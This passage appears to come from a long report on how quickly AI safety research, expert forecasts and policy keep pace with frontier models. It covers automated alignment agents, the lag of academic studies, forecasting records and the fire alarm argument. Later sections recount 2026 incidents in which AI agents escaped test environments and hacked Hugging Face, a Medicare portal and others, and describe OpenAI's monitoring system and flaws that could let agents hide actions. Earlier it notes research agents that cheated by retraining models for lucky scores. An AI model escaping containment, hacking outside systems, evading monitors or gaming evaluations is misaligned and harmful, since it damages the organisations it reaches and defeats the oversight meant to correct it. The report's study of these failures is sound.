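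The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score it closed. A method that raised a model's score from 60 to 90 per cent would close 75 per cent of the gap. If any one of a problem's tests failed to improve, the method got no credit for that problem. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the problem. Models trained with these methods also beat the untrained models on tests the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

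Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for the human researchers. The human figure is the average for their proposals, while the agents' figure is an average of their best results in several runs. The agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. The human researchers also could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents made about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues accept that this was not a direct comparison.

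In a test closer to a laboratory's real work, they also asked Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version reached an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. The best method used only about 2,400 training examples.

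Such agents could greatly shorten the search for a remedy. Eight months passed between the discovery of emergent misalignment and the paper on inoculation prompting, and agents that test dozens of ideas in a weekend might have reduced that to weeks. They would have helped much less with OpenAI's sycophancy problem, because a remedy already existed. When Chen and colleagues' agents worked on sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods followed an approach published in 2023. OpenAI had no test to show that it needed a remedy and no process for stopping the release.

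The agents also need people to have already found the problem and built a good way to measure it. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures are too new or too rare to have tests, and that others may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, which would make each attempt slow. They did not check whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning.

Faster remedies could also give false confidence. Dubiński and colleagues' models looked safe on standard tests but misbehaved when a request resembled their bad training data, so an agent that tries hundreds of methods might choose one that only hides the problem. Hidden tests and simulated conversations reduce this risk but can't rule it out. The methods may also have weakened the models in ways the study could not measure well. The models' ability to follow instructions fell in all ten main experiments, by 9.5 to 12 percentage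 points in five of them, but the check on general abilities could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

The agents sometimes cheated as well. A monitoring program flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had retrained the same model to try for a lucky score. None of the winning methods involved cheating, but a more determined agent might hide it better. A laboratory would have to check such agents' work before using it, which would use up some of the time they saved.

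### Findings that nobody adopted

These cases are not a fair sample of safety research. We can date them because a company published a paper, withdrew a model or announced a change of plan. A laboratory that reads about a danger and does nothing has no reason to say so. Counting only the visible cases therefore makes the response look faster than it is, a bias like the one caused by unpublished medical studies.

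Secrecy can also make laboratories look slower than they are. OpenAI's main reward signal was already limiting sycophancy before April 2025, but the company said so publicly only after the signal had failed. Other developers may have adopted safety findings without disclosing it, because no incident made them do so.

Chen and colleagues' study gives limited evidence that developers did not fully use some findings. For each of the ten problems they studied, they found a released model that could still improve a lot on several published tests. They chose small models that did badly, so the study can't show how common such neglect is.

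A better estimate would come from following every safety paper from a single year, whether or not anything came of it. Researchers could do part of this by running the published tests on every new model. They would need a company's private records to learn whether it had changed its training or its rules for releasing models.

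## How far published studies and expert forecasts trail the models

Officials rarely test AI systems themselves. They learn about AI from published studies and experts' forecasts, so their knowledge can be out of date even when the studies are sound. The typical study tests a model well behind the best one available. Forecasters have also badly underestimated some test results, though this doesn't prove that they generally react too little to new evidence.

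### The models that researchers test

In *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor searched a catalogue of academic work from January 2022 to April 2026 for papers about language models and found 112,303 candidates. They used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law and education, and gave numerical results.

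Each paper's gap is the difference in score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between the best model it tested and the best model publicly available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart.

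The 10.45-point gap equals a little over eight months of progress at the frontier's pace after April 2024, about 15 points a year. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after that date than before. At the earlier pace of roughly 8 points a year, the gap would equal 16 months. Gringras and Salahshoor use an average of 12.5 points a year for the whole period, which gives ten months.

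Delay accounts for only part of this gap. In 4,014 papers, researchers tested a model even though its developer had a stronger one in the same family, released within 90 days of the tested model. In 2,588 of those papers, they tested GPT-3.5 Turbo rather than GPT-4. Many may have chosen the cheaper or free version, but the audit did not examine their reasons. Some papers also identify the model only as "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor usually count as GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they instead guessed the version from the date, the median gap fell to 9.01 points.

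Papers continue to use models long after their release. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the most common main model in papers from early 2026, followed by the original GPT-4, released in March 2023. Studies trail the available models by a median of 3.09 points in scientific reasoning and 12.63 points in education.

The gap is also widening by 4.07 points a year (95 per cent confidence interval 3.75 to 4.45). That is about a third of the best models' yearly gain, so the models studied in papers are improving about two-thirds as fast.

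The gap could have widened even if researchers had not become slower. If they had always been ten months behind, the gap would have been about 6.5 points at the pace before April 2024 and 12.5 points at the later pace, which could explain roughly half of the widening between 2023 and 2026. But a study of 11,628 records on language models in medicine suggests that the delay has grown too. *Frontier Lag* reports that the study, by Raad Bin Tareaf and colleagues (2026), found a widening lag between the release of the newest model a paper named and the paper's publication.

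### The missing dates

The audit's weak point is that most papers don't report when the researchers ran their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor obtained usable full texts for 4,757 papers, and only 18.4 per cent of these included a test date. For the rest, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the day of the model's release if that was later. The median gap depends heavily on this assumption.

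| Assumed time of testing | Median gap (ECI points) | Months at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Day of publication | 14.84 | 12 |
| 180 days before publication | 10.45 | 8 |
| 365 days before publication | 3.83 | 3 |
| Date stated in the paper (746 papers only) | 3.52 | 3 |

In the 746 papers that state a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap is only 3.52 points. One explanation is that most researchers test their models much earlier than the audit assumes. Assuming a one-year delay between testing and publication gives almost the same gap as using the stated dates. If so, researchers usually start with a fairly current model, and newer models come out while they analyse the results and wait for publication.

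The other explanation is that researchers who record the date are unusual. Among papers with full text, 28 per cent in medicine gave a date, compared with 5 per cent in coding. The odds of giving one were also three to five times as high for papers on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as for papers on other developers' models. Researchers who document their work carefully may also take more care to use a recent model. The audit can't show how much each explanation contributes.

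Anyone who wants to shorten the delay needs to know its cause. Faster peer review would help if the models age while papers wait, and grants that pay for access to the best models would help if researchers start with old ones. The cause matters much less to an official reading a new paper, who mainly needs to know how far the tested models trail the best model on the day of publication. The top row of the table gives that comparison, which requires hardly any guesses about testing dates and puts the median paper about a year behind.

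In April 2026, the average model in newly published papers was 22.46 points below the frontier, or about 18 months of progress at 15 points a year. A minority of papers on very old models raises this average gap above the median. The best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the frontier, so a rival developer can apparently reproduce a capability before a typical academic study has described it.

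Missing dates weaken the audit's estimate of the gap's size more than its finding that the gap is growing. The gap on the ECI widened by at least 1.83 points a year under every delay that Gringras and Salahshoor assumed. It also widened on two other capability scales, one based on which models' answers people prefer.

### Conclusions about "AI"

Studies of old models would mislead fewer readers if they limited their conclusions to the models they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 per cent of abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models in general, with a confidence interval of 47.3 to 57.9 per cent. The odds of such a conclusion rise by 23 per cent with each year of publication. In their hypothetical example, a study tests GPT-4o mini, a small model, without letting it reason at length or search the web. The abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis,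 and a newspaper reports that AI fails at it.

Even readers of the full paper may not learn how capable the tested system was. Among full papers on models that can reason at length, 21.2 per cent report whether the researchers had switched extended reasoning on, compared with 2.2 per cent of abstracts. Gringras and Salahshoor propose that journals require the exact model version, the reasoning setting, and a statement of whether the paper is about the best models or a particular type. The testing date is not one of these three requirements, but it is on their longer checklist, and a separate version of that checklist makes it compulsory.

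The audit doesn't show that any particular paper is wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any experiments with newer models, so they can't say how many conclusions would change. They also didn't establish why researchers chose older models, how much of the gap peer review causes, or whether officials had relied on the papers. They found no clear difference in strength between the models used in papers with negative conclusions and those used in papers with positive ones, so the audit doesn't support the suspicion that critics of AI make it look bad by testing old systems.

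### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasts could make up for slow publication, because a good forecaster can anticipate results before they are published. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a contest to test this. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best scores that models would achieve on several benchmarks over the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model at the time scored 6.9 per cent.

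The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022 and 52 per cent by June 2025. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that Google's Minerva model scored 50.3 per cent in June 2022, almost the score forecast for 2025.

The other results were less one-sided. The best model scored 67.5 per cent on a broad test of academic knowledge, against a forecast of 57.1. Progress was slower than expected on recognising images altered to fool the program, at 66.6 per cent against a forecast of 70.4. The mathematics result depended on timing, because Google published it on the day the question closed, and the forecasters would have looked much better if the deadline had been a day earlier.

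AI progress also surprised forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. The participants were experts on AI and other risks, and superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. The median superforecaster gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median expert gave 8.6 per cent. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal score.

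This result surprised almost everyone. In the bet that followed their 2021 debate on takeoff, Christiano gave AI a less than 8 per cent chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 per cent. One unlikely event doesn't prove a forecaster is badly calibrated, since events with a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about once in 43 times. But the tournament's participants also underestimated progress on other AI benchmarks. Across four benchmarks, including the Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of about 10 per cent, and experts about 25 per cent.

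In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, the Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. Most of the longer-range forecasting questions have no outcome yet, so this is a judgement about where the trend is heading.

### When the surveys asked

AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers several times. It asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which it calls high-level machine intelligence, and when they will be able to take over every occupation. The table gives the years by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50 per cent chance of each.

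| Answers collected | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence hardly changed in the six years to 2022, a period that included GPT-3 and the scaling laws. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than one year. The 2022 respondents answered a few months before ChatGPT was released, and the 2023 respondents answered seven months after GPT-4. The researchers probably already knew about GPT-3 in 2022, so the timing suggests that many changed their minds only when they could use a capable model themselves.

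The dates also show how uncertain the respondents were. The two dates in the 2023 survey are 69 years apart, even though anything that can do every task should be able to do every job. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this gap to full automation also requiring businesses to adopt the technology. Their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, was mostly drafted by language models under the researchers' direction. They add that rewording a question about the same development can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. Wording is unlikely to explain the 13-year change, since AI Impacts asked the same question both times, but its effect on answers is a good reason not to treat 2047 as a precise date.

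Surveys become outdated while people are still citing them. A journal published the results of the 2023 survey in October 2025, two years after researchers had answered it, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still called it the most recent large survey of experts. On Epoch AI's scores, GPT-4 is about 7 points above GPT-3.5, which was available during the 2022 survey. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was 28 points above GPT-4. The best models had therefore improved about four times as much since the 2023 survey as they had between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

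Smaller panels can answer more often. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed one in April and May 2026 and published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panel's definition of AGI required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. These dates show that up-to-date experts don't necessarily expect AGI soon, though they can't be compared directly with the dates from the AI Impacts surveys.

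### Why revisions should average zero

*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) explains when experts who keep revising their forecasts in the same direction should have made the whole change at the start. Forecasters can often predict the direction of their next revision, but the average of their possible revisions, weighted by probability, should be zero.

He gives an example about the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a future model will be frighteningly capable. If it is, she will put the risk at 50 per cent, and if it isn't, she will put it at 10 per cent. Her estimate today should be

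0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42 per cent

She will probably raise her estimate by 8 points, but there is a 20 per cent chance that she will lower it by 32. Since 0.8 × 8 and 0.2 × 32 both equal 6.4, the possible changes cancel out, so she can't improve today's estimate by raising it in advance.

A forecaster can set her estimate too low by failing to imagine how she will react to future evidence. While a capable model is still far off, she might guess that its arrival would raise her estimate only to 20 per cent, which makes her current overall estimate 18 per cent. When the model arrives, she finds it alarming and raises her estimate to 50 per cent. She had expected a model this good, so its arrival gave her little new information, and her earlier estimate was too low by her own standards.

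This reasoning also limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind. If a forecaster's estimate is 1 per cent, she can't believe there is more than a 50 per cent chance that it will later reach 2 per cent. If she did, that possibility alone would put her current estimate above 1 per cent. For the same reason, she can't put the chance of a tenfold increase above 10 per cent.

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he estimated a 5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65 per cent chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then, which implied a risk of about 8 per cent if such systems were built. He soon realised that he would be much more worried than that if he faced a machine that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, and he more than doubled his estimate.

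A steady rise in worry can be reasonable. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, about a boat on a river. There is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10 per cent chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk is 8 per cent. If there is no waterfall, they will pass a sign saying so a mile downstream. They will probably see no sign, and their risk will then rise to 10 per cent, although they will still expect to survive. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI is likely but probably safe can expect to become slightly more worried as it approaches, but this wouldn't explain a jump from 8 to 50 per cent.

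The rule applies to probabilities, but a median date can drift even when the forecaster makes no mistakes. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5 per cent chance of arriving in each year, if it has not already arrived. Her median is always between 13 and 14 years away, so it moves a year later each year AGI does not arrive. A forecast that slowly moves later therefore does not necessarily mean the forecaster was overconfident before. The 13-year shift in the AI Impacts survey is more striking because the date moved earlier.

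### Have forecasters under-reacted?

Forecasters under-react when they revise an estimate by less than new evidence justifies. If a result justifies raising an estimate from 50 to 70 per cent, they might go to 60, then 65, and reach 70 only after several more revisions. The benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022 are consistent with this, as is the long period in which the expert survey estimates barely changed.

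However, those misses are not independent. Faster progress in language models affected results on the MATH benchmark, the Olympiad and the tests of academic knowledge at once, so several wrong forecasts may reflect one surprise. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay notes a similar pattern in financial markets, where interest-rate forecasts seem to change predictably. Forecasters who are still learning about a slow-moving trend can miss in the same direction several times without reasoning badly.

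The evidence at the time was also more mixed than it now looks, and a careful reader could have had good reasons to expect a slowdown. Another commenter recalls that between about 2018 and 2021, several people argued that AI progress would probably slow down. OpenAI had estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months. At that rate, a single run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so the trend had to end soon. The true doubling time turned out to be about 6 to 10 months, which left much more room for growth. Developers also got more from their computing once DeepMind had corrected the scaling laws.

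Some forecasters learned quickly from their errors. In *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt compared forecasts that several groups had made in 2022 for the middle of 2023. The combined forecast of Metaculus users was well calibrated and slightly better than his own. The superforecasters in the persuasion tournament probably underestimated progress. How much a group under-reacts may therefore depend on how closely its members follow the field.

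Metaculus forecasts for AGI have not moved steadily earlier. Sarma and colleagues say that Metaculus users once expected AGI in about 50 years, but by 2025 expected it in about five, or around 2030, even when the definition included skill with robots. On 26 July 2026, the median forecast was October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a weaker version. The 2032 date is about two years later than the rounded 2025 figure. The passage of time could explain much of that shift, but if users were still catching up with evidence of rapid progress, the date should have moved earlier.

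They may also have decided that high test scores are weaker evidence of general ability than they once thought. Minerva did so well on MATH partly because Google had trained it further on mathematical and scientific writing. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the ceiling of leading benchmarks within two years and that some test questions end up in training data. A forecaster could be wrong about an Olympiad medal in 2025 and still be right to expect AGI in 2047. Nobody can check the AGI forecast yet, and the RAND report lists the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses.

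In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to test whether forecasters use their information fully, without waiting for the outcome. If they do, one revision should not help to predict the next, but if they under-react, a revision will tend to be followed by another in the same direction. The three AI Impacts surveys contain only two revisions for each question, and the pattern differs between questions. The date for high-level machine intelligence moved 1 year earlier and then another 13 years earlier, while the date for full automation of labour moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier. Different people also answered each survey.

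A fairer test would ask the same people every few months how likely AGI is by a fixed year, because median dates drift naturally. Researchers could then check whether forecasters who raised their estimates after one model's release tended to raise them again before the next.

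## Whether warnings lead to action: the fire alarm argument and the incidents of 2026

People can believe a forecast of danger and still not act on it. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that researchers would keep waiting for a clear signal that powerful AI was near, and that no such signal would come. Others hoped that a visible accident would prompt the action that forecasts could not. The first serious test of that hope came in 2026, when AI agents broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. Laboratories changed their practice within weeks. By the end of November, the US government had produced a voluntary agreement but no new law.

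### The fire alarm argument

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. A student who was alone reacted 75 per cent of the time. When two actors in the room ignored the smoke, the figure was 10 per cent. The researchers also tested eight groups of three real students, and in five groups nobody did anything, even when the smoke made them cough. If each of the three had reacted independently with a 75 per cent chance, the share of groups in which somebody reacted would have been

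1 − 0.25<sup>3</sup> ≈ 98 per cent

The actual share was three groups in eight, or 38 per cent.

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) attributes this to fear of embarrassment. Nobody wants to seem panicky, so each student acts calm while glancing at the others, who are acting calm too. A fire alarm lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it. It has this effect even if it isn't good evidence of a fire. Yudkowsky could not remember any alarm in his life that had signaled a real fire, and he considers smoke under a door a stronger sign.

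Some AI researchers said that AGI was too far away for useful work on its safety. Yudkowsky took this to mean that they would start that work once some event showed AGI was close. He thought no such event would come, because people could always dispute what an event meant.

Even inventors have failed to foresee their own inventions. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939, three years before he ran a chain reaction in uranium, Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that one was impossible. People outside the leading project know even less. A reader of the fire alarm essay compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1, where the expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up.

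Impressive results don't settle the matter, because they may only show that a task was easier than people thought. Yudkowsky argues that when the chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, observers learned more about chess than about progress towards AGI. He found DeepMind's success at Go more significant because its program used more general methods, but someone could still argue that Go had turned out to be easy too.

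Yudkowsky also considered what leading researchers said would convince them that AGI was near. Some were waiting until they could see how to build it with their existing tools, or until their own work stopped feeling difficult. But laboratories pay their best engineers to do whatever is hardest, so the work will feel difficult until AGI is built. The tools also improve quickly. He estimated that one student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

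Other researchers wanted to see a machine that seemed intelligent in conversation. Yudkowsky thought that such a machine would already be an AGI. A later reader of his essay pointed out that ChatGPT suggests he was wrong. But ChatGPT supports his main claim, because experts still disagreed about how close AGI was even though many people found ChatGPT intelligent.

He also doubted that confident long forecasts had much thought behind them. At a conference, a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two answered tentatively. One said that programs would not reach 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then between 50 and 60 per cent, and within months a new result reached about 70.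 That was still below the level the panellist had ruled out, but probably much closer to it than the panellist had expected.

Readers raised two objections that still matter. One reader, who expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did, replied that a lack of visible signs is at least weak evidence that AGI is not close. Another pointed out that people leave a building when an alarm rings partly because they have practised since childhood. On that view, the AI field could choose an event in advance, even a rather arbitrary one, and practise responding to it.

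### Grace's critique and the employees' letter

Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued in her 2021 essay *Beyond fire alarms* that a fire alarm is the wrong comparison for the public discussion of AI. People may stay in a smoky room because they are embarrassed to leave, but also because they take the others' calm as evidence that the smoke is harmless. She also doubted that people need a single signal before they can worry about a large risk. People discuss AI over years, and a survey, a report or a statement from someone they respect can make it a little easier to take the danger seriously.

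*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from AI company employees published in July 2026, has 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing the most advanced work.

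John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI built ChatGPT, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Yudkowsky had said that only a fire alarm could create this kind of common knowledge, and that AI would never have one. By 2026, over a thousand people in the industry were evidently willing to sign despite the risk of looking foolish.

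However, the letter doesn't show general agreement that AGI is near. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute that spring still expected it in 2050. The signatories asked only for the ability to slow down, not for anyone to do so yet.

### Warning shots and the example of COVID-19

A fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense would signal to everyone that AGI is close, while a warning shot shows that AI is dangerous, whether or not AGI is close. The online explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives an AI trying to break out of a laboratory as a typical warning shot. It suggests that an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad could serve as a fire alarm, but only if people had widely agreed beforehand that general reasoning would soon follow. There was no such agreement when AI systems reached the gold-medal score in 2025.

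Some people expected an accident to change minds where argument had failed. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagined an "AI Chernobyl" that would transform public attitudes at once, such as a fairly limited AI program attacking a nuclear power station. But the reader also warned that a global catastrophe might come without any smaller accident first. Christiano's hope that earlier AI systems would alarm people into acting is a milder version of the same expectation.

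The strongest counterexample is COVID-19. The pandemic killed millions of people and disrupted almost every country, so the warning about future pandemics could hardly have been clearer. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending about $65 billion to prepare for the next one, but Congress provided little of it. The World Health Organization's members did not adopt an agreement on pandemics until May 2025, and the United States took no part. Yudkowsky had already cited the pandemic as a reason to doubt Christiano's hope.

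Governments responded quickly to the emergency itself, and several vaccines were ready within a year. They did much less about prevention, whose benefits are uncertain and may come after the politicians who paid for it have left office. This suggests an AI accident might lead to rapid repairs but few lasting rules.

An AI accident also differs from a pandemic in ways that could help or hinder reform. Investigators can often identify the company responsible. Victims can sue that company, and it can change its systems without a vote in parliament. But it earns money from the dangerous technology and may fear falling behind competitors if it stops.

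### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's August technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI didn't work out until four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

Other laboratories had similar problems. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. Meta has also said that its AI systems hacked into places they should not have, KPBS reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

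| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | An AI agent accesses a Medicare portal | 25 days before |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 0 |
| 20 July | OpenAI attributes the attack to its agents | 7 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a training pause | 36 |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research publish outside reports | 44 |
| 10 September | The US government receives notice of the Medicare access | 59 |
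| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive calls for slower AI development | 61 |
| 20 September | Another OpenAI agent gets out of its restricted environment | 69 |
| 29 September | Six companies sign an accord at the White House | 78 |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training its most capable models | 80 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 126 |

News of the Medicare case took much longer to reach the people who could act on it. An agent got into a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, more than three weeks before the Hugging Face attack in July. The government learned of this 84 days later, a period that includes the time taken both to notice the access and to report it. If officials had known within three weeks, they would have had a warning before the attack. In late September, CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S.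 government website data* (2026) brought OpenAI's contacts with government sites to wider attention.

### What the laboratories stopped and changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, describes the company's response to the July attack. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on work where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold.

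In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI stopped work more broadly after the September incident. Reuters then reported that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

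| Laboratory | What it stopped | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | frontier models running code or using internet tools in research, July | in stages; much work on its Astra models was still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI | reinforcement learning on models intended for release | after two weeks |
| OpenAI | its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August |
| Anthropic | riskier training environments | after several weeks |
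| OpenAI | training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, September | 1 October |
| Anthropic | initial training of its next flagship model, November | January 2027 at the earliest |

OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company did not disclose the restart until 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. Until then, outsiders could reasonably have believed that training was still paused.

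Some of the changes will probably last longer than the pauses did. OpenAI now more strictly isolates any code its models write, and aims to stop an agent that breaks through one barrier from reaching the whole internet. It also monitors much more of its research. Before the attack, it had mainly monitored internal use of its best models and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, leaving some other work with tools unmonitored. KPBS reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. As with sycophancy, OpenAI did not turn what people inside the company knew into a rule until something went wrong.

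Under the new system, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated reviewers, which examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and if they can't, they should stop the activity. The company estimates that the system uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the model use it monitors.

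This is close to a real fire alarm, because staff who stop an expensive experiment don't have to prove it is dangerous and don't look foolish if it turns out to be safe. Yudkowsky was writing about how the world would recognise that AGI was near, which no instruction could settle. But a company can decide in advance which events should stop its own work, much as the reader who mentioned fire drills suggested.

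Anthropic's November delay is the longest pause so far. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities work to safety, monitoring and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic had also fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for part of the lost time. He said the company would extend the delay if its security was not good enough by January, although earlier in the year Anthropic had dropped its general pledge to pause.

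OpenAI's caution about agents in its laboratories has not stopped it from selling agents to many more people. In late September it introduced "dots", agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, have their own cloud computers and can work around the clock. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) reports that dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and that on 2 December OpenAI extended them to subscribers paying $20 a month. OpenAI says dots have become less likely to ask again for permission that a user has already given, but still check before important actions. A customer's agent differs from a research model taking a hacking test, and the public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests.

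### Whether it happened again

OpenAI's July response did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an agent in a training run gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and the Press Trust of India reported that the agent had contacted an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes the security upgrades made after the July attack as insufficient.

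The September incident was smaller, however, and OpenAI reacted much faster, beginning the pause the same day. In July, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its own agents as the likely cause, and by then Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in. Detection and shutdown had apparently improved more than containment.

OpenAI then had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found unknown software flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws before it restarted training. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

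On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal monitoring system during a pilot earlier in 2026. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards in its live systems, but according to The Straits Times, they had not verified this. Both of OpenAI's lines of defence therefore had faults in 2026.

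The public record is too incomplete to show whether incidents are becoming rarer. In its lawsuit, California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the Vietnamese newspaper Sài Gòn Giải Phóng (*Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, 2026), citing NBC News, the company had made only 27 of these public. OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since July. A month without a new announcement could mean that no incident occurred, or that OpenAI had not yet found or disclosed one.

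Closer outside inspection could settle more of this. In November OpenAI announced a pilot that lets METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce examine unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems from inside the company. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that Apollo, which will look for signs of sabotage by models, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance. OpenAI can also withhold material to protect security or trade secrets. The inspectors can therefore test the defences OpenAI chooses to show them, but they can't establish how often those defences fail elsewhere.

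### The political response

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators.

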